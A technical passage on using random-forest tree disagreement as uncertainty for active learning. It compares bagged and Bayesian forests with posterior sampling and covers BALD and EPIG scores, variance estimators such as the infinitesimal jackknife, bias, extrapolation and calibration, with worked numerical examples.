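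| Rule learned by the tree | Share of trees |
|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.35 | 19.5% |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 48.4% |
| Threshold at 0.65 | 19.5% |
| Class 0 everywhere | 6.25% |
| Class 1 everywhere | 6.25% |

Only the trees with a threshold at 0.5 agree with all four labels. The other 52% lie outside the version space because each was trained without at least one example near the boundary. At 0.38, every rule in the version space predicts class 0, yet 26% of the trees vote for class 1. At 0.49, the posterior probability of class 1 is 45%, but 26% of the trees again vote for it. BALD computed from the trees is therefore 0.82 bits at both inputs, even though observing the label at 0.38 would provide no information.

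The equality between disagreement and error also fails for bagged trees. Two posterior draws disagree on 6.7% of inputs, and one draw is wrong on 6.7% on average over the possible true thresholds. Two bagged trees disagree on 20% of inputs, but one tree is wrong on 15%.

The trees still disagree mostly near the boundary, and as the data grow, their thresholds approach it at about the same rate as the version space shrinks. Query by bagging could therefore work well without the theorem, and Körner and Wrobel found evidence that it does. They ran it with 20 trees on 12 datasets and compared several measures of disagreement against random choice. Querying the example with the smallest gap between the two leading classes beat random choice on nine datasets and lost on none. Querying by the entropy of the committee's class probabilities, which equals BALD when every tree is fully confident, won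 on seven and lost on one.

Melville and Mooney's method, Active-Decorate, departs further from posterior sampling. It trains committee members partly on artificial examples whose labels tend to contradict the current committee, to force disagreement. It needed the fewest labels to reach a target accuracy on ten of 15 datasets, while query by bagging needed the fewest on four. This suggests that a committee can be useful without resembling posterior samples, but the comparison does not isolate the quality of the queries, because each method also made its final predictions with its own committee.

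### The Bayesian bootstrap

A better argument for the analogy starts from the bootstrap. Donald Rubin proposed a Bayesian version of it in 1981, which Clyde and Lee describe in *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap*. In this model, the population consists of the observed examples Z₁, …, Z_n, which occur with unknown probabilities ω₁, …, ω_n. Rubin's prior is proportional to Π 1/ωᵢ. Combining it with the likelihood of having seen each example once gives a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) posterior, in which every set of probabilities that sums to one is equally likely. Dividing each of n independent exponential random numbers by their total gives a sample from this posterior.

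Any quantity that can be computed from a population can be given a posterior by repeatedly drawing the weights and computing the quantity from each draw. For example, if 7 of 10 seeds sprouted, the sprouting rate in each draw is the total weight of those seven seeds. Across draws, this rate has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.138.

The ordinary bootstrap does almost the same thing, except that its weights are multiples of 1/n and can be zero. In the seed example, it gives a standard deviation of 0.145. Clyde and Lee note that the weights have the same average and correlations under both methods, but their variance is larger under the ordinary bootstrap by a factor of (n + 1)/n, a difference of 2% with 50 examples. Bagging can therefore be treated as a slightly coarse Bayesian calculation. When Clyde and Lee used Rubin's bootstrap instead of the ordinary one in a test on ozone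 measurements, averaging 25 regression trees gave a squared error 22% lower than that of a single tree, similar to the reduction Breiman got with ordinary bagging.

### The tree that the algorithm would fit to the population

Taddy, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Forests*, apply this reasoning to whole trees. They regard the greedy tree-growing algorithm as a function T that takes a population and returns a tree. If the population F were known, T(F) would be known as well. Since F is uncertain, T(F) has a posterior, and the following procedure samples from it:

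1. Draw an exponential random weight for every training example.
2. Grow a tree on the weighted examples, searching all features at each split.
3. Repeat for as many trees as needed.

Taddy and colleagues call the result a Bayesian forest. Under Rubin's model, each of its trees is an exact posterior draw of the tree that the algorithm would fit to the population. This is the strongest sense in which trees are posterior samples, and it doesn't require the true relationship to be a tree.

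An ordinary random forest comes close to a Bayesian forest in accuracy. In a simulation with 100 training examples, the Bayesian forest's prediction error was about 1% lower than the random forest's, and on California house-price data the difference was about 0.5%. Taddy and colleagues conclude that people can use standard random forest software and still rely on the Bayesian interpretation for intuition.

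### From that tree to the true function

BALD and EPIG need hypotheses about how labels depend on inputs. A posterior for T(F) instead describes the output of an algorithm, which can differ from the true relationship even when the algorithm is trained on the whole population.

If each tree is limited to one split and the target y equals x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best split is at 0.5 and the leaves predict 0.25 and 0.75. As the data grow, every tree in the forest converges on these values. At x = 0, the trees then all predict nearly the same value, 0.25, while the true value is 0. Deeper trees reduce this error, but a greedy algorithm that stops splitting at some point can also converge on the wrong function. The trees' agreement then reflects certainty about what the algorithm will do rather than about the true function.

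The four-label example is even more awkward for the Bayesian reading. Exponential weights are never zero, so every tree in a Bayesian forest sees all four examples. The split at 0.5 separates the classes perfectly whatever the weights are, and every tree chooses it. The forest has no disagreement anywhere:

| Committee | Inputs on which two members disagree | Average error of one member |
|---|---|---|
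| Draws from the version space | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary bagged trees | 20% | 15% |
| Trees of a Bayesian forest | 0% | 5% |

The Bayesian forest correctly shows no uncertainty about T(F), because Rubin's model allows only reweightings of the four examples. But it also shows no uncertainty about the threshold, and that is the uncertainty a query should resolve. Ordinary bagging guides queries better here, but only because it sometimes leaves out the examples next to the boundary. With noisy labels or several features, the weights can change which split is chosen, so the trees of a Bayesian forest do differ.

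This happens because the model has no prior on functions. It treats each observed input-label pair as a separate category and contains no assumption about the labels of nearby inputs. Clyde and Lee point out that both bootstraps put weight only on observed pairs, which raises a theoretical problem when the resulting models predict at new inputs. In active learning, nearly all the candidates are new inputs. The trees' predictions for them depend on how the algorithm places its thresholds, and the posterior provides no information about where to place them.

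The scores also require a likelihood for each tree, but in Rubin's model the likelihood applies only to the population weights. A tree that fits the full training set badly therefore has the same weight in the forest as one that fits it well.

Reweighting also gives no probability to labels that have not yet occurred. If all 10 seeds had sprouted, every reweighting would give a sprouting rate of exactly 1, whereas a uniform prior on the rate would give an average of 11/12 and allow for a seed that fails. In a region where the few labels so far agree, all the trees may be certain and the acquisition scores zero, however little evidence there is. The problem is worst with small datasets. In the simulation with 100 examples, a forest that uses all the data for each tree and draws its candidate thresholds at random slightly outperformed both the Bayesian and the ordinary forest. Taddy and colleagues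 say this is because a sample that small represents the population poorly, which leaves the forest's posterior overfitted. Active learning usually begins with fewer than 100 labels.

One remedy is to include examples that nobody has observed. *Generalized Bayesian Ensemble Survival Tree (GBEST) model* (2025) replaces the ordinary bootstrap in bagged trees with one that has a proper prior. The user supplies a guess F₀ at the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and a number k that sets how many examples the guess counts as. For the 10 sprouted seeds, a guess of even odds with k = 2 restores the average of 11/12. The paper aims for stable and accurate survival predictions and does not use the method to choose queries. Its prior is also over the distribution of the data, so the greedy algorithm still determines which function each posterior sample of that distribution produces.

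### Feature subsets and leaf size as settings of the posterior

Taddy and colleagues' derivation searches every feature at every split. scikit-learn's default regression forest does too, so its trees are close to samples of T(F). Its default classifier searches a random subset, which adds a source of variation that the Bayesian bootstrap does not cover. The variance of the trees' predictions at an input then has two parts:

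Var(prediction) = Var_F(E[prediction | F]) + E_F(Var[prediction | F])

F is the reweighted data, and the inner mean and variance are over the random choice of features. The term Var_F(E[prediction | F]) comes from uncertainty about the population. The term E_F(Var[prediction | F]) would remain even if we knew the population exactly, so no label can remove it, but BALD still counts it as epistemic uncertainty.

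When Taddy and colleagues grew 100 trees on the house price data, with at least 3,500 of the 20,640 districts in each leaf, every tree made its first two splits on median income. They show mathematically that reweighting the data almost never changes the best split when a group is large enough, so the trees differ mainly further down, where groups are small. If the forest had searched only 2 of the 8 features at each split, income would have been available for the first split in only a quarter of the trees, and more data would not change that share. Many trees would still split on income lower down, so their predictions would differ less than their structures.

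Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, distinguish the two sources of randomness in the same way. They accept bootstrapping as a principled approximation of one kind of epistemic uncertainty, the variation of the fitted model from sample to sample. They argue that random feature subsets help prediction but do not explore the plausible hypotheses in a principled way. They instead use a committee of all sparse trees that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

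Leaf size has an even more direct influence. Take the earlier seed setting where 1,000 of 2,000 seeds sprouted, and suppose that temperature and moisture varied slightly from seed to seed. The posterior for the sprouting rate, if it is the same for all of them, has a standard deviation of 0.011. Now suppose that each tree's leaf at this setting holds m independent labels, so that its prediction has a standard deviation of √(0.25/m):

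| Examples in a leaf | Standard deviation between trees | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 bits |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.007 bits |

The posterior itself would give a BALD score of about 0.0004 bits. The table is idealized. Real trees share training examples, which makes them agree more, but the training algorithm chooses splits that produce groups with lopsided labels, which makes them agree less. Still, the table shows that a setting the user chose for other reasons can change the score more than a hundredfold on the same data.

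Users could regard leaf size and the number of features per split as an implicit prior, since both affect which trees are likely before any data arrive. However, an ordinary prior loses its influence as data accumulate. With one example per leaf, the trees can keep disagreeing about a label as random as a coin toss, no matter how much data is collected. Taddy and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a minimum probability in each leaf, and used at least three examples per leaf when comparing prediction error. To make the trees' spread resemble a posterior, a user would have to increase the number of examples per leaf as the dataset grows.

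### What happens when a label arrives

Query by committee also replaces its committee after each label, drawing the new members from the updated posterior, which is the old posterior reweighted by Bayes' rule. Regrowing a forest would be harmless if the distribution of its trees changed in the same way.

The four-label example shows that it does not. Suppose the learner queries 0.49 and the answer is class 1. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of every tree that voted for class 0 there falls to zero. This removes the trees with thresholds at 0.5 and 0.65 and those that predict class 0 everywhere. The remaining trees either have a threshold at 0.35 or predict class 1 everywhere. They all predict class 1 at 0.4, where the learner already has a label of class 0, so the update has eliminated every tree that fitted the earlier data.

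Regrowing the forest gives a more sensible result. A tree trained on both 0.4 and 0.49 has its threshold at 0.445, a value that no tree in the old forest had. Across all 3,125 bootstrap samples of the five examples, 74% of the new trees vote for class 1 at 0.49, and the rest contradict the label the learner has just obtained.

A true posterior also has a property that can be checked without knowing the right answer. Its current prediction must equal the average of its future predictions, weighted by how probable it considers each possible label. Otherwise the learner would expect to change its mind in a known direction. For the share of trees that vote for class 1 at 0.38, the calculation is:

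| Method of updating | If 0.49 is class 1 | If 0.49 is class 0 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the old trees | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| Regrowing the forest | 32% | 7% | 13% |

The current share is 26%. Reweighting preserves it on average, and regrowing halves it. The acquisition score is also too high. Every old tree casts the same vote at 0.49 as at 0.38, so EPIG predicts that the label at 0.49 will remove all 0.82 bits of uncertainty about 0.38. After regrowing, an average of 0.50 bits remains, so the label removes less than half of the predicted amount.

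Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the corresponding mismatch in neural networks to the networks' size. Exact updates of so many parameters are infeasible, and the approximations used instead can give wrong estimates of how much uncertainty new labels will remove. The researchers trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from 10 examples and again from 10,000. With three common approximations, much of the uncertainty classed as irreducible after 10 examples was gone after 10,000. With another, the uncertainty classed as irreducible grew on many inputs. Fully grown trees have the opposite error, because none of their uncertainty is classed as irreducible.

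Their solution is to train most of the network on unlabelled data, keep that part fixed, and update only a small final component as labels arrive. The updates can then be closer to those the scores assume. The nearest equivalent for a forest would be to keep the splits and update only the label counts in the leaves. This would also bring the update closer to the assumed one, but the forest would not get the new splits that made regrowing work better in the example.

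Kirsch treats the bootstrapped training data as the unknown parameter of a forest, and argues that active learning needs no prior because it does not matter how the current distribution over models arose. This answers the objection that a forest has no explicit prior, but it does not justify predictions of a new label's effect, which still assume a Bayesian update.

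## Mathematical analysis of disagreement between trees

A fully grown tree always returns a training label. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* points out that this makes the forest a weighted nearest-neighbour method. If wᵢ is the share of trees that return the label of example i at an input x, the forest predicts Σ wᵢyᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Most of the weight goes to examples close to x, where closeness depends mainly on the features the trees split on.

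In simple cases, the weights are enough to calculate how much the trees disagree and to compare this disagreement with the uncertainty of the forest's prediction. Figures below without a named source are direct calculations for idealized cases, not published results.

### BALD as the entropy of the votes

Fully grown classification trees output only 0 or 1, unless identical inputs have different labels. The average tree entropy that BALD subtracts is therefore zero, and the score equals the entropy of the votes. This is the same score used in entropy sampling, an older method that ranks inputs by the entropy of the model's averaged prediction. Switching from entropy sampling to BALD with scikit-learn's default random forest classifier therefore doesn't change the queries, except where identical inputs have different labels.

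Suppose 20 labelled examples share the weight equally at x, and each label is an independent toss of a fair coin. The share of trees voting for class 1 is then the share of heads in 20 tosses, and the expected BALD score is 0.96 bits. With 200 examples it rises to 0.996 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, although it should fall towards zero as evidence accumulates that the labels are random. Milder noise has a similar but smaller effect. If 90% of labels belong to class 1, the expected score is 0.43 bits with 20 examples and approaches 0.47 bits as their number grows.

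The score is lower at a clean boundary between two classes. Suppose many examples are evenly spaced along one feature, with class 0 on the left and class 1 on the right. As in the earlier four-label example, a tree can misplace its threshold when the bootstrap omits examples next to the boundary. On a given side, the bootstrap omits the nearest example with probability 0.37, the nearest two with 0.14 and the nearest three with 0.05. Right beside the boundary, about 27% of trees vote for the wrong class, which gives a score of 0.84 bits.

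The contested stretch also shrinks as more examples are labelled, because it extends only about three labelled examples to each side. With 1,000 labelled examples, it covers about 0.6% of the feature's range. If a tenth of the range has coin-toss labels, that noisy stretch is about 17 times as wide and has a higher average score. A learner that always queries the highest-scoring examples would therefore use most of its labels in the noisy stretch.

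EPIG is less exposed to this problem because it also depends on the trees' votes at the target. A tree's vote at a candidate in the noisy stretch depends on which of the random labels it returns. Its vote at a distant target depends on other examples, so the two votes are nearly independent and the true EPIG score is close to zero. But if the target is also in the noisy stretch and every tree puts it in the same leaf as the candidate, each tree's two votes always match, and EPIG for that target is as high as BALD.

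### What the Laplace correction changes

Shaker and Hüllermeier's correction to the class fractions brings the subtracted term back. For a leaf with n examples, of which n_y belong to class y, and C classes in total, the probability of y becomes

p(y) = (n_y + 1) / (n + C)

With Laplace smoothing and two classes, a leaf holding a single example gives that example's class a probability of 2/3 and has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If four trees with such leaves split two against two, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but BALD is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for the same trees without smoothing.

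Dividing every score by the same number would leave the queries unaffected, but the correction does more than that, because its effect depends on leaf size:

| Votes of four trees | Examples in each leaf, all of one class | BALD, plain fractions | BALD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 1 | 1.00 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 3 against 1 | 1 | 0.81 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 2 against 2 | 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.59 bits |
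| 3 against 1 | 10 | 0.81 bits | 0.46 bits |

With plain fractions, an even split between one-example leaves ranks above a 3–1 split between ten-example leaves, but with the correction it ranks far below.

The correction often helps because it discounts noisy regions far more than clean boundaries. Where each label is equally likely to be either class, pure leaves are small, since a run of identical labels along one feature averages only two examples. Beside a clean boundary, a pure leaf can hold hundreds.

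The benefit is smallest in the first rounds, when few labels exist and every leaf is small. It also depends on details that have little to do with evidence. With ten classes and one example per leaf, an even split of the trees between two classes gives a disagreement score of only 0.02 bits. With two classes, counting a leaf's only example three times because the bootstrap drew it three times raises the probability of its class from 2/3 to 4/5. If a leaf stretches from a dense cluster into an unexplored region, the whole cluster is counted as evidence about the unexplored part.

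Shaker and Hüllermeier also measure epistemic uncertainty using only the label counts within leaves. A possible class rate θ is more plausible the closer the likelihood of the leaf's labels under θ is to their likelihood under the best-fitting rate. A class has strong support if some plausible θ clearly favours it, and the epistemic uncertainty is the support of the less supported class. This is 1/3 for a leaf with one example and about 0.001 for a pure leaf with ten. The forest's value is the average over trees, so with one-example leaves it is 1/3 whether the trees split evenly or all agree. The measure therefore reflects a shortage of examples in the leaves but does not measure disagreement between trees.

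### Noise in the spread of regression trees

For regression, the usual score is the between-tree spread, the variance of the trees' predictions at x. Suppose that each leaf holds one example, that the true function is constant near x, and that the labels have independent noise with variance s. Suppose also that the weights do not depend on the noise. The expected spread is then

E[Σ wᵢyᵢ² − (Σ wᵢyᵢ)²] = s(1 − Σ wᵢ²)

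The forest's prediction is a weighted average of the same labels, so its variance is sΣ wᵢ². O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives this second expression for classification forests, with the variance of each binary label in place of s. The two quantities add up to s, so when one rises the other falls. For s = 1 and equal weights:

| Neighbours sharing the weight | Between-tree spread | Variance of the forest's prediction |
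|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As labels accumulate in this region, the forest's prediction becomes more reliable, but the trees disagree more. The spread of their predictions approaches the noise variance, which more labels cannot reduce.

With 20 neighbours and σ² = 1, the Gaussian information score ½ log(1 + k/σ²) is 0.48 bits if k is the trees' spread of 0.95, but 0.035 bits if k is 0.05, the variance of an average of 20 labels. Using the trees' disagreement therefore overstates the information gained from the next label about fourteenfold.

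Real trees violate the assumption about the weights. O'Connell notes that the algorithm uses the labels to choose its splits, so the labels affect which examples a tree averages. This can change the exact figures, but a tree still cannot separate noise from signal in a leaf with one example.

### The part of the variance that averaging removes

The same opposition appears without any assumption about leaves or weights. Let v be the variance of one tree's prediction at x, taken over new training sets and over the tree's own randomness. Let r be the correlation between the predictions of two trees grown on the same training set. According to *Random Forests*, the average of K trees has variance

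rv + (1 − r)v/K

As K grows, the variance of the average over K trees approaches rv. The difference between two trees has variance 2v − 2rv. The spread is half the average squared difference between trees, so its expected value is (1 − r)v, which is the part of a single tree's variance that averaging removes. The flat regression example is a special case with v = s and r = Σ wᵢ².

The textbook chapter gives 0.05 or lower as a typical correlation r between bootstrapped trees. At r = 0.05, the spread among the trees is 19 times the variance of a large forest. At r = 0.5, the two are equal. One of the chapter's exercises shows that the correlation between two bootstrapped sample means is about 0.5, which explains why the bootstrap gave nearly the right uncertainty for a seed's sprouting rate in the earlier example but gives a very different answer for trees. Averaging over bootstrap samples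 helps an unstable tree much more than a sample mean, which barely benefits.

Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, note that the variance between trees is the standard bootstrap estimate of the variance of a single tree. As in the Bayesian bootstrap view, it describes uncertainty about a single tree, not about the forest that the user predicts with.

Searching fewer features at each split can increase disagreement among the trees while reducing the variance of the forest. The textbook chapter reports this pattern in a simulation with 50 features and 500 training sets of 100 examples each. As the trees searched fewer features, the variance among trees grown on the same training set increased and the variance of the forest decreased. On California housing data with 8 features, however, Wager and colleagues estimated that the forest's variance was lowest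 with 4 features per split and higher at both extremes, because very restricted trees became so variable that their lower correlation no longer compensated.

Ranking inputs by spread can also give a different order from ranking them by the forest's variance. An input with v = 1 and r = 0.05 has a spread of 0.95 and a forest variance of 0.05. Another with v = 0.5 and r = 0.4 has a spread of 0.30 and a forest variance of 0.20. Choosing by spread selects the first input, although the forest's variance is four times as large at the second.

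The correlation r cannot be measured directly from a single forest. Once the training data are fixed, the trees are independent draws from the same procedure, so the covariance between two of them at x is zero. Two trees are correlated only when the training data vary. The textbook chapter warns against confusing r with the average correlation between the fitted trees' predictions across many inputs.

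Dividing the spread by the number of trees does not solve this, because the result estimates how much the forest's prediction would change if someone grew another K trees on the same data. With r = 0.05, v = 1 and 100 trees, the estimate is 0.0095, while the forest's actual variance is 0.0595. O'Connell shows that confidence intervals for class probabilities built this way shrink to a point as trees are added, until they almost never contain the true probability.

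### The infinitesimal jackknife

Estimating the forest's own variance requires knowing how its prediction depends on individual training examples. The bootstrap supplies this information for free, because each tree's sample contains some examples several times and others not at all. The infinitesimal jackknife, which Efron had developed for bagging and Wager and colleagues extended to random forests, uses the formula

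V = Σᵢ Cov(Nᵢ, t(x))²

Here Nᵢ is the number of times that example i appears in a tree's bootstrap sample, t(x) is the tree's prediction, and the covariance is over trees. The covariance measures how far the forest's prediction at x would move if example i counted slightly more, and it is positive if trees with extra copies of example i predict higher values at x. The sum of the squared covariances over all examples approximates the variance of the forest's prediction over new training sets.

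As a check, the method can be applied to a sample mean. The covariance for example i is then (yᵢ − ȳ)/n, where ȳ is the mean label, and the sum of squares is Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/n², the usual estimate of the variance of a mean. For trees, a further advantage is that random feature choices do not affect the covariances in a very large forest, because those choices are unrelated to the bootstrap counts. The between-tree spread includes all of this randomness.

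The difficulty is the number of trees. Every estimated covariance contains some random error, and squaring turns errors of either sign into positive contributions. Wager and colleagues show that the total bias is about nv̂/K, where n is the number of training examples and v̂ is the between-tree variance. They subtract this amount, which removes the bias but not the remaining noise. Their approximations give the following figures for 100 training examples, a between-tree variance of 0.95 and a limiting estimate of 0.05:

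| Trees | Bias before correction | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.005 |

With scikit-learn's default of 100 trees, the corrected estimate is nearly useless and often negative. With 1,000 trees, it can distinguish candidates that differ greatly. In general, the number of trees has to grow in proportion to n with the correction and n^1.5 without it. The older jackknife, which compares trees trained on an example with trees that were not, needs about 1.7 times as many trees for the same accuracy.

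Small training sets cause a separate error that adding more trees cannot fix. The infinitesimal jackknife tends to underestimate the variance because it ignores the joint effects of several examples, while the older jackknife overestimates it because it overcounts those effects. In a simulation with 25 training examples, the size at which many active learning projects begin, Wager and colleagues found that the average of the two estimates was nearly unbiased.

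### Variance from subsamples and from simulated labels

Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, change the forest to make its variance easier to analyse. They grow each tree on a random subsample of q training examples, drawn without replacement. The forest is then an average of one function over many subsamples, which statisticians call a U-statistic, and such averages approach a normal distribution under fairly mild conditions. With K trees, the variance is approximately

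(q²/n)c₁ + v/K

where c₁ is the covariance between the predictions of two trees whose subsamples share exactly one example, and v is again the variance of one tree. The first term is due to the limited training data, and the second to the limited number of trees.

To estimate c₁, the program picks one training example, grows several hundred trees on subsamples that all include it, and averages their predictions at x. It repeats this for other examples and takes the variance of the averages. The same trees also serve as the forest, so there is no second round of training. Using 50 examples with 500 trees each still requires 25,000 trees, but Mentch and Hooker point out that trees on small subsamples take little time to grow.

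The theory requires the subsample size q to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of training examples n. With 10,000 training examples, q should be well below 100, which still allows useful trees. With 50, the square root is about 7, and a tree grown on fewer than 7 examples can have only a few splits.

Both this approach and the infinitesimal jackknife assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Active learning breaks this assumption because it chooses each example using a score that depends on earlier labels.

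O'Connell holds the inputs fixed and asks how the prediction would vary if the labels were different. His method fits a model of the labels, uses it to generate artificial labels for the training inputs, and grows two forests with independent randomness on each artificial dataset. The covariance between the two forests' predictions, across datasets, estimates rv. Random errors from the finite number of trees cancel on average because they are independent in the two forests. In 36 simulated settings with binary labels, the mean error of the estimate was between −0.007 and +0.007. With numerical labels, the average estimate was too high in all 36 settings, because the fitted noise variance includes some of the model's own error. Each estimate used 150 artificial datasets, and therefore 300 forests. Growing that many forests in every round is feasible when each label takes a day in the laboratory,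 but hardly feasible when labels arrive every few seconds.

### Bias that all the trees share

These methods estimate how much the prediction would vary around its own average. Mentch and Hooker stress that their intervals are for the expected prediction, which may differ from the true function at x. This difference is the bias, and averaging the trees does not reduce it because a forest has the same bias as each of its trees.

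*Bootstrap Bias Corrections for Ensemble Methods* (2015) states that when users tune a forest for accuracy, the bias in a prediction is generally as large as the standard error. In that case, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time.

A spam experiment by Wager and colleagues shows that a forest's predictions can be stable but biased. They trained forests on 3,065 e-mails with 57 features. With 5 candidate features per split, almost all predictions had standard errors below 0.1, but many of the predicted probabilities were in the middle of the range. A forest with 19 candidate features per split usually classified those e-mails the same way, but with more extreme probabilities. Wager and colleagues concluded that bias limited the first forest and that the data contained enough information for confident predictions. The two forests had almost the same accuracy,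 at 95.1% and 95.2%.

That near-tie is misleading for active learning. If the trees vote with full confidence, moving the vote share from 0.95 to 0.80 leaves the decision unchanged but raises BALD from 0.29 to 0.72 bits. Bias can therefore inflate the score where the available features already determine the label. Elsewhere it lowers the score, because trees that make the same mistake agree with each other.

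### Inputs beyond the outermost splits

A tree's thresholds lie between training values, so increasing a feature beyond its largest training value cannot change the outcome of any test on that feature. Every tree's prediction therefore stays constant, as do the between-tree spread and BALD.

Suppose the true function is f(x) = x, and the training set has 20 noise-free labels at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Above 1, each tree returns the largest label in its bootstrap sample. The forest's prediction is 0.97 at every such input:

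| Input | Error of the forest | Standard deviation between trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | less than 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 0.04 |

The trees disagree only slightly more at 10 than in the middle of the data, but the error there is thousands of times larger. The uncertainty of a straight line fitted by Bayesian regression would increase with distance from the data.

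*On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization* (Kim and Choi, 2022) shows that a milder form of the problem also exists inside the range of the data. A forest's variance can change only where some tree has a threshold, so it is the same at almost any two neighbouring points. Kim and Choi attribute this mainly to the fixed rule for placing thresholds. They also list poor uncertainty estimates outside the data as an unsolved weakness of tree models, including their own. In the earlier four-label example, BALD is the same almost everywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, whereas the correct posterior is most uncertain at 0.5.

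Constant regions produce ties in a pool, because candidates that fall into the same leaf in every tree have identical scores. The order of rows in the file may then decide which one the program queries. Adding the distance to the nearest labelled example would break the ties, but distance requires a common scale for the features, which forests don't otherwise need. A score that increased without limit with distance would also select the most remote candidates first, and these are often errors or oddities. The constant spread does little harm if the targets resemble the training data. It matters most in exploration, for instance when a chemist wants to learn about compounds unlike any measured so far.

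### When the ranking is still useful

An acquisition score only has to put the candidates in a useful order, so a defender of the spread can accept all of these results about its size. If r were the same everywhere, (1 − r)v and rv would rank the candidates identically. A more general form of the regression formula shows when the order is informative. If the true function takes the value fᵢ at example i, the expected spread with one-example leaves is

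s(1 − Σ wᵢ²) + [Σ wᵢfᵢ² − (Σ wᵢfᵢ)²]

The part in square brackets is the variance of the true function among the neighbours of x. If the noise variance and the number of neighbours are similar across the pool, the noise term is nearly constant, so the variance of the function determines the expected ranking.

The actual spread also varies by chance. With 20 equally weighted neighbours and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the noise contributes 0.95 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 between sets of labels. A linear function has to change by about 1.9 noise standard deviations across the neighbourhood to contribute 0.31. With weaker slopes, most candidates at the top of a large ranking are there because their neighbours happen to have scattered labels.

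Unequal noise is a bigger problem. A flat region with noise variance 1 and 20 neighbours has an expected spread of 0.95. A noiseless region where the function rises by 1 across the neighbourhood has a spread of about 0.08. Ranking by spread puts the flat region far ahead, although a label from the sloping region would be much more informative.

When labels have no noise, as in deterministic computer simulations, they vary within a neighbourhood only because the function does. For a function with slope b across a neighbourhood of width h, this variance is about b²h²/12. Doubling the distance between labelled examples therefore quadruples the variance, and filling a gap with new labels reduces it. The highest scores go to regions where the function is steep and examples are sparse, which is also where a piecewise constant model makes its largest errors. In a related result, Wager and colleagues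 found that the sampling variance of a bagged tree fitted to a step function spiked at each of the function's four jumps.

When labels are noisy, a user can enlarge the leaves to reduce the spread between trees. If each tree averages m distinct neighbours with equal weight, the expected spread in a flat region becomes s(1/m − Σ wᵢ²). With 20 equally weighted neighbours and s = 1, it is 0.95 for m = 1, 0.15 for m = 5 and 0.05 for m = 10, where it equals the variance of the forest's prediction. Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler recommended at least five examples per leaf for regression, while scikit-learn's default is one. In classification, larger leaves lower BALD where labels are random, as in the earlier seed example.

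Larger leaves need not make predictions much worse. In a simulation in the textbook chapter, changing the minimum leaf size between 5 and 50 had only a modest effect on the test error. The effect of larger leaves on the forest's own variance is less clear. O'Connell argues that they raise it, because trees with coarser partitions resemble each other more. In the formula sΣ wᵢ², however, the variance falls if larger leaves spread the weight over more examples.

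Larger leaves do not help with inputs beyond the range of the data, where each tree returns an average of several outer labels instead of the outermost one. They are also hard to use at the start. With 10 labels and at least five per leaf, a tree can make at most one split, so the trees can differ in little except where they split.

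## Measurements of calibration on held-out data

A user can compare a forest's outputs with the true values of labelled examples held out from training. Published studies make three such comparisons. Some compare predicted class probabilities with how often the classes occur, some count how often regression intervals contain the true value, and some test whether errors are more common where the forest's uncertainty is higher. A forest can do well on one of these and badly on another.

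### Class probabilities and observed frequencies

Suppose a forest gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease. It is calibrated at that value if about 60 of them have the disease. A reliability curve makes this comparison across the full range of predicted probabilities. The analyst sorts held-out examples into bins by predicted probability, then plots the share of each bin that belongs to the class against the bin's average prediction. If the forest is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two values, weighted by the number of examples in each bin.

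A forest that predicted the overall disease rate for every patient would be calibrated, but its predictions would not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The Brier score penalizes this lack of discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the class and y is 1 if the example belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25, and predictions that are certain and correct score 0. At any input, the expected score is lowest when p is the true probability.

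Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, split the expected Brier score into parts to show how it depends on the size of a tree. Calibration loss comes from a gap between the probability a tree states and the class frequency among the inputs that receive it. Grouping loss arises when a tree gives the same probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The rest is randomness in the labels. Their small example with one feature gives these values for a single tree:

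| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Fully grown | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

These scores add the squared errors for both classes, so they are twice what the definition above would give. Randomness contributes about 0.35 to each score. The fully grown tree scores worse than a tree with no splits.

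Averaging the trees' predictions corrects much of this miscalibration. Where both labels are equally likely, each fully grown tree predicts a probability of 0 or 1 and is badly calibrated, but the forest's average is close to the correct 0.5. BALD is still near its maximum there, so a well-calibrated forest can give its highest scores to points whose labels would provide no useful information.

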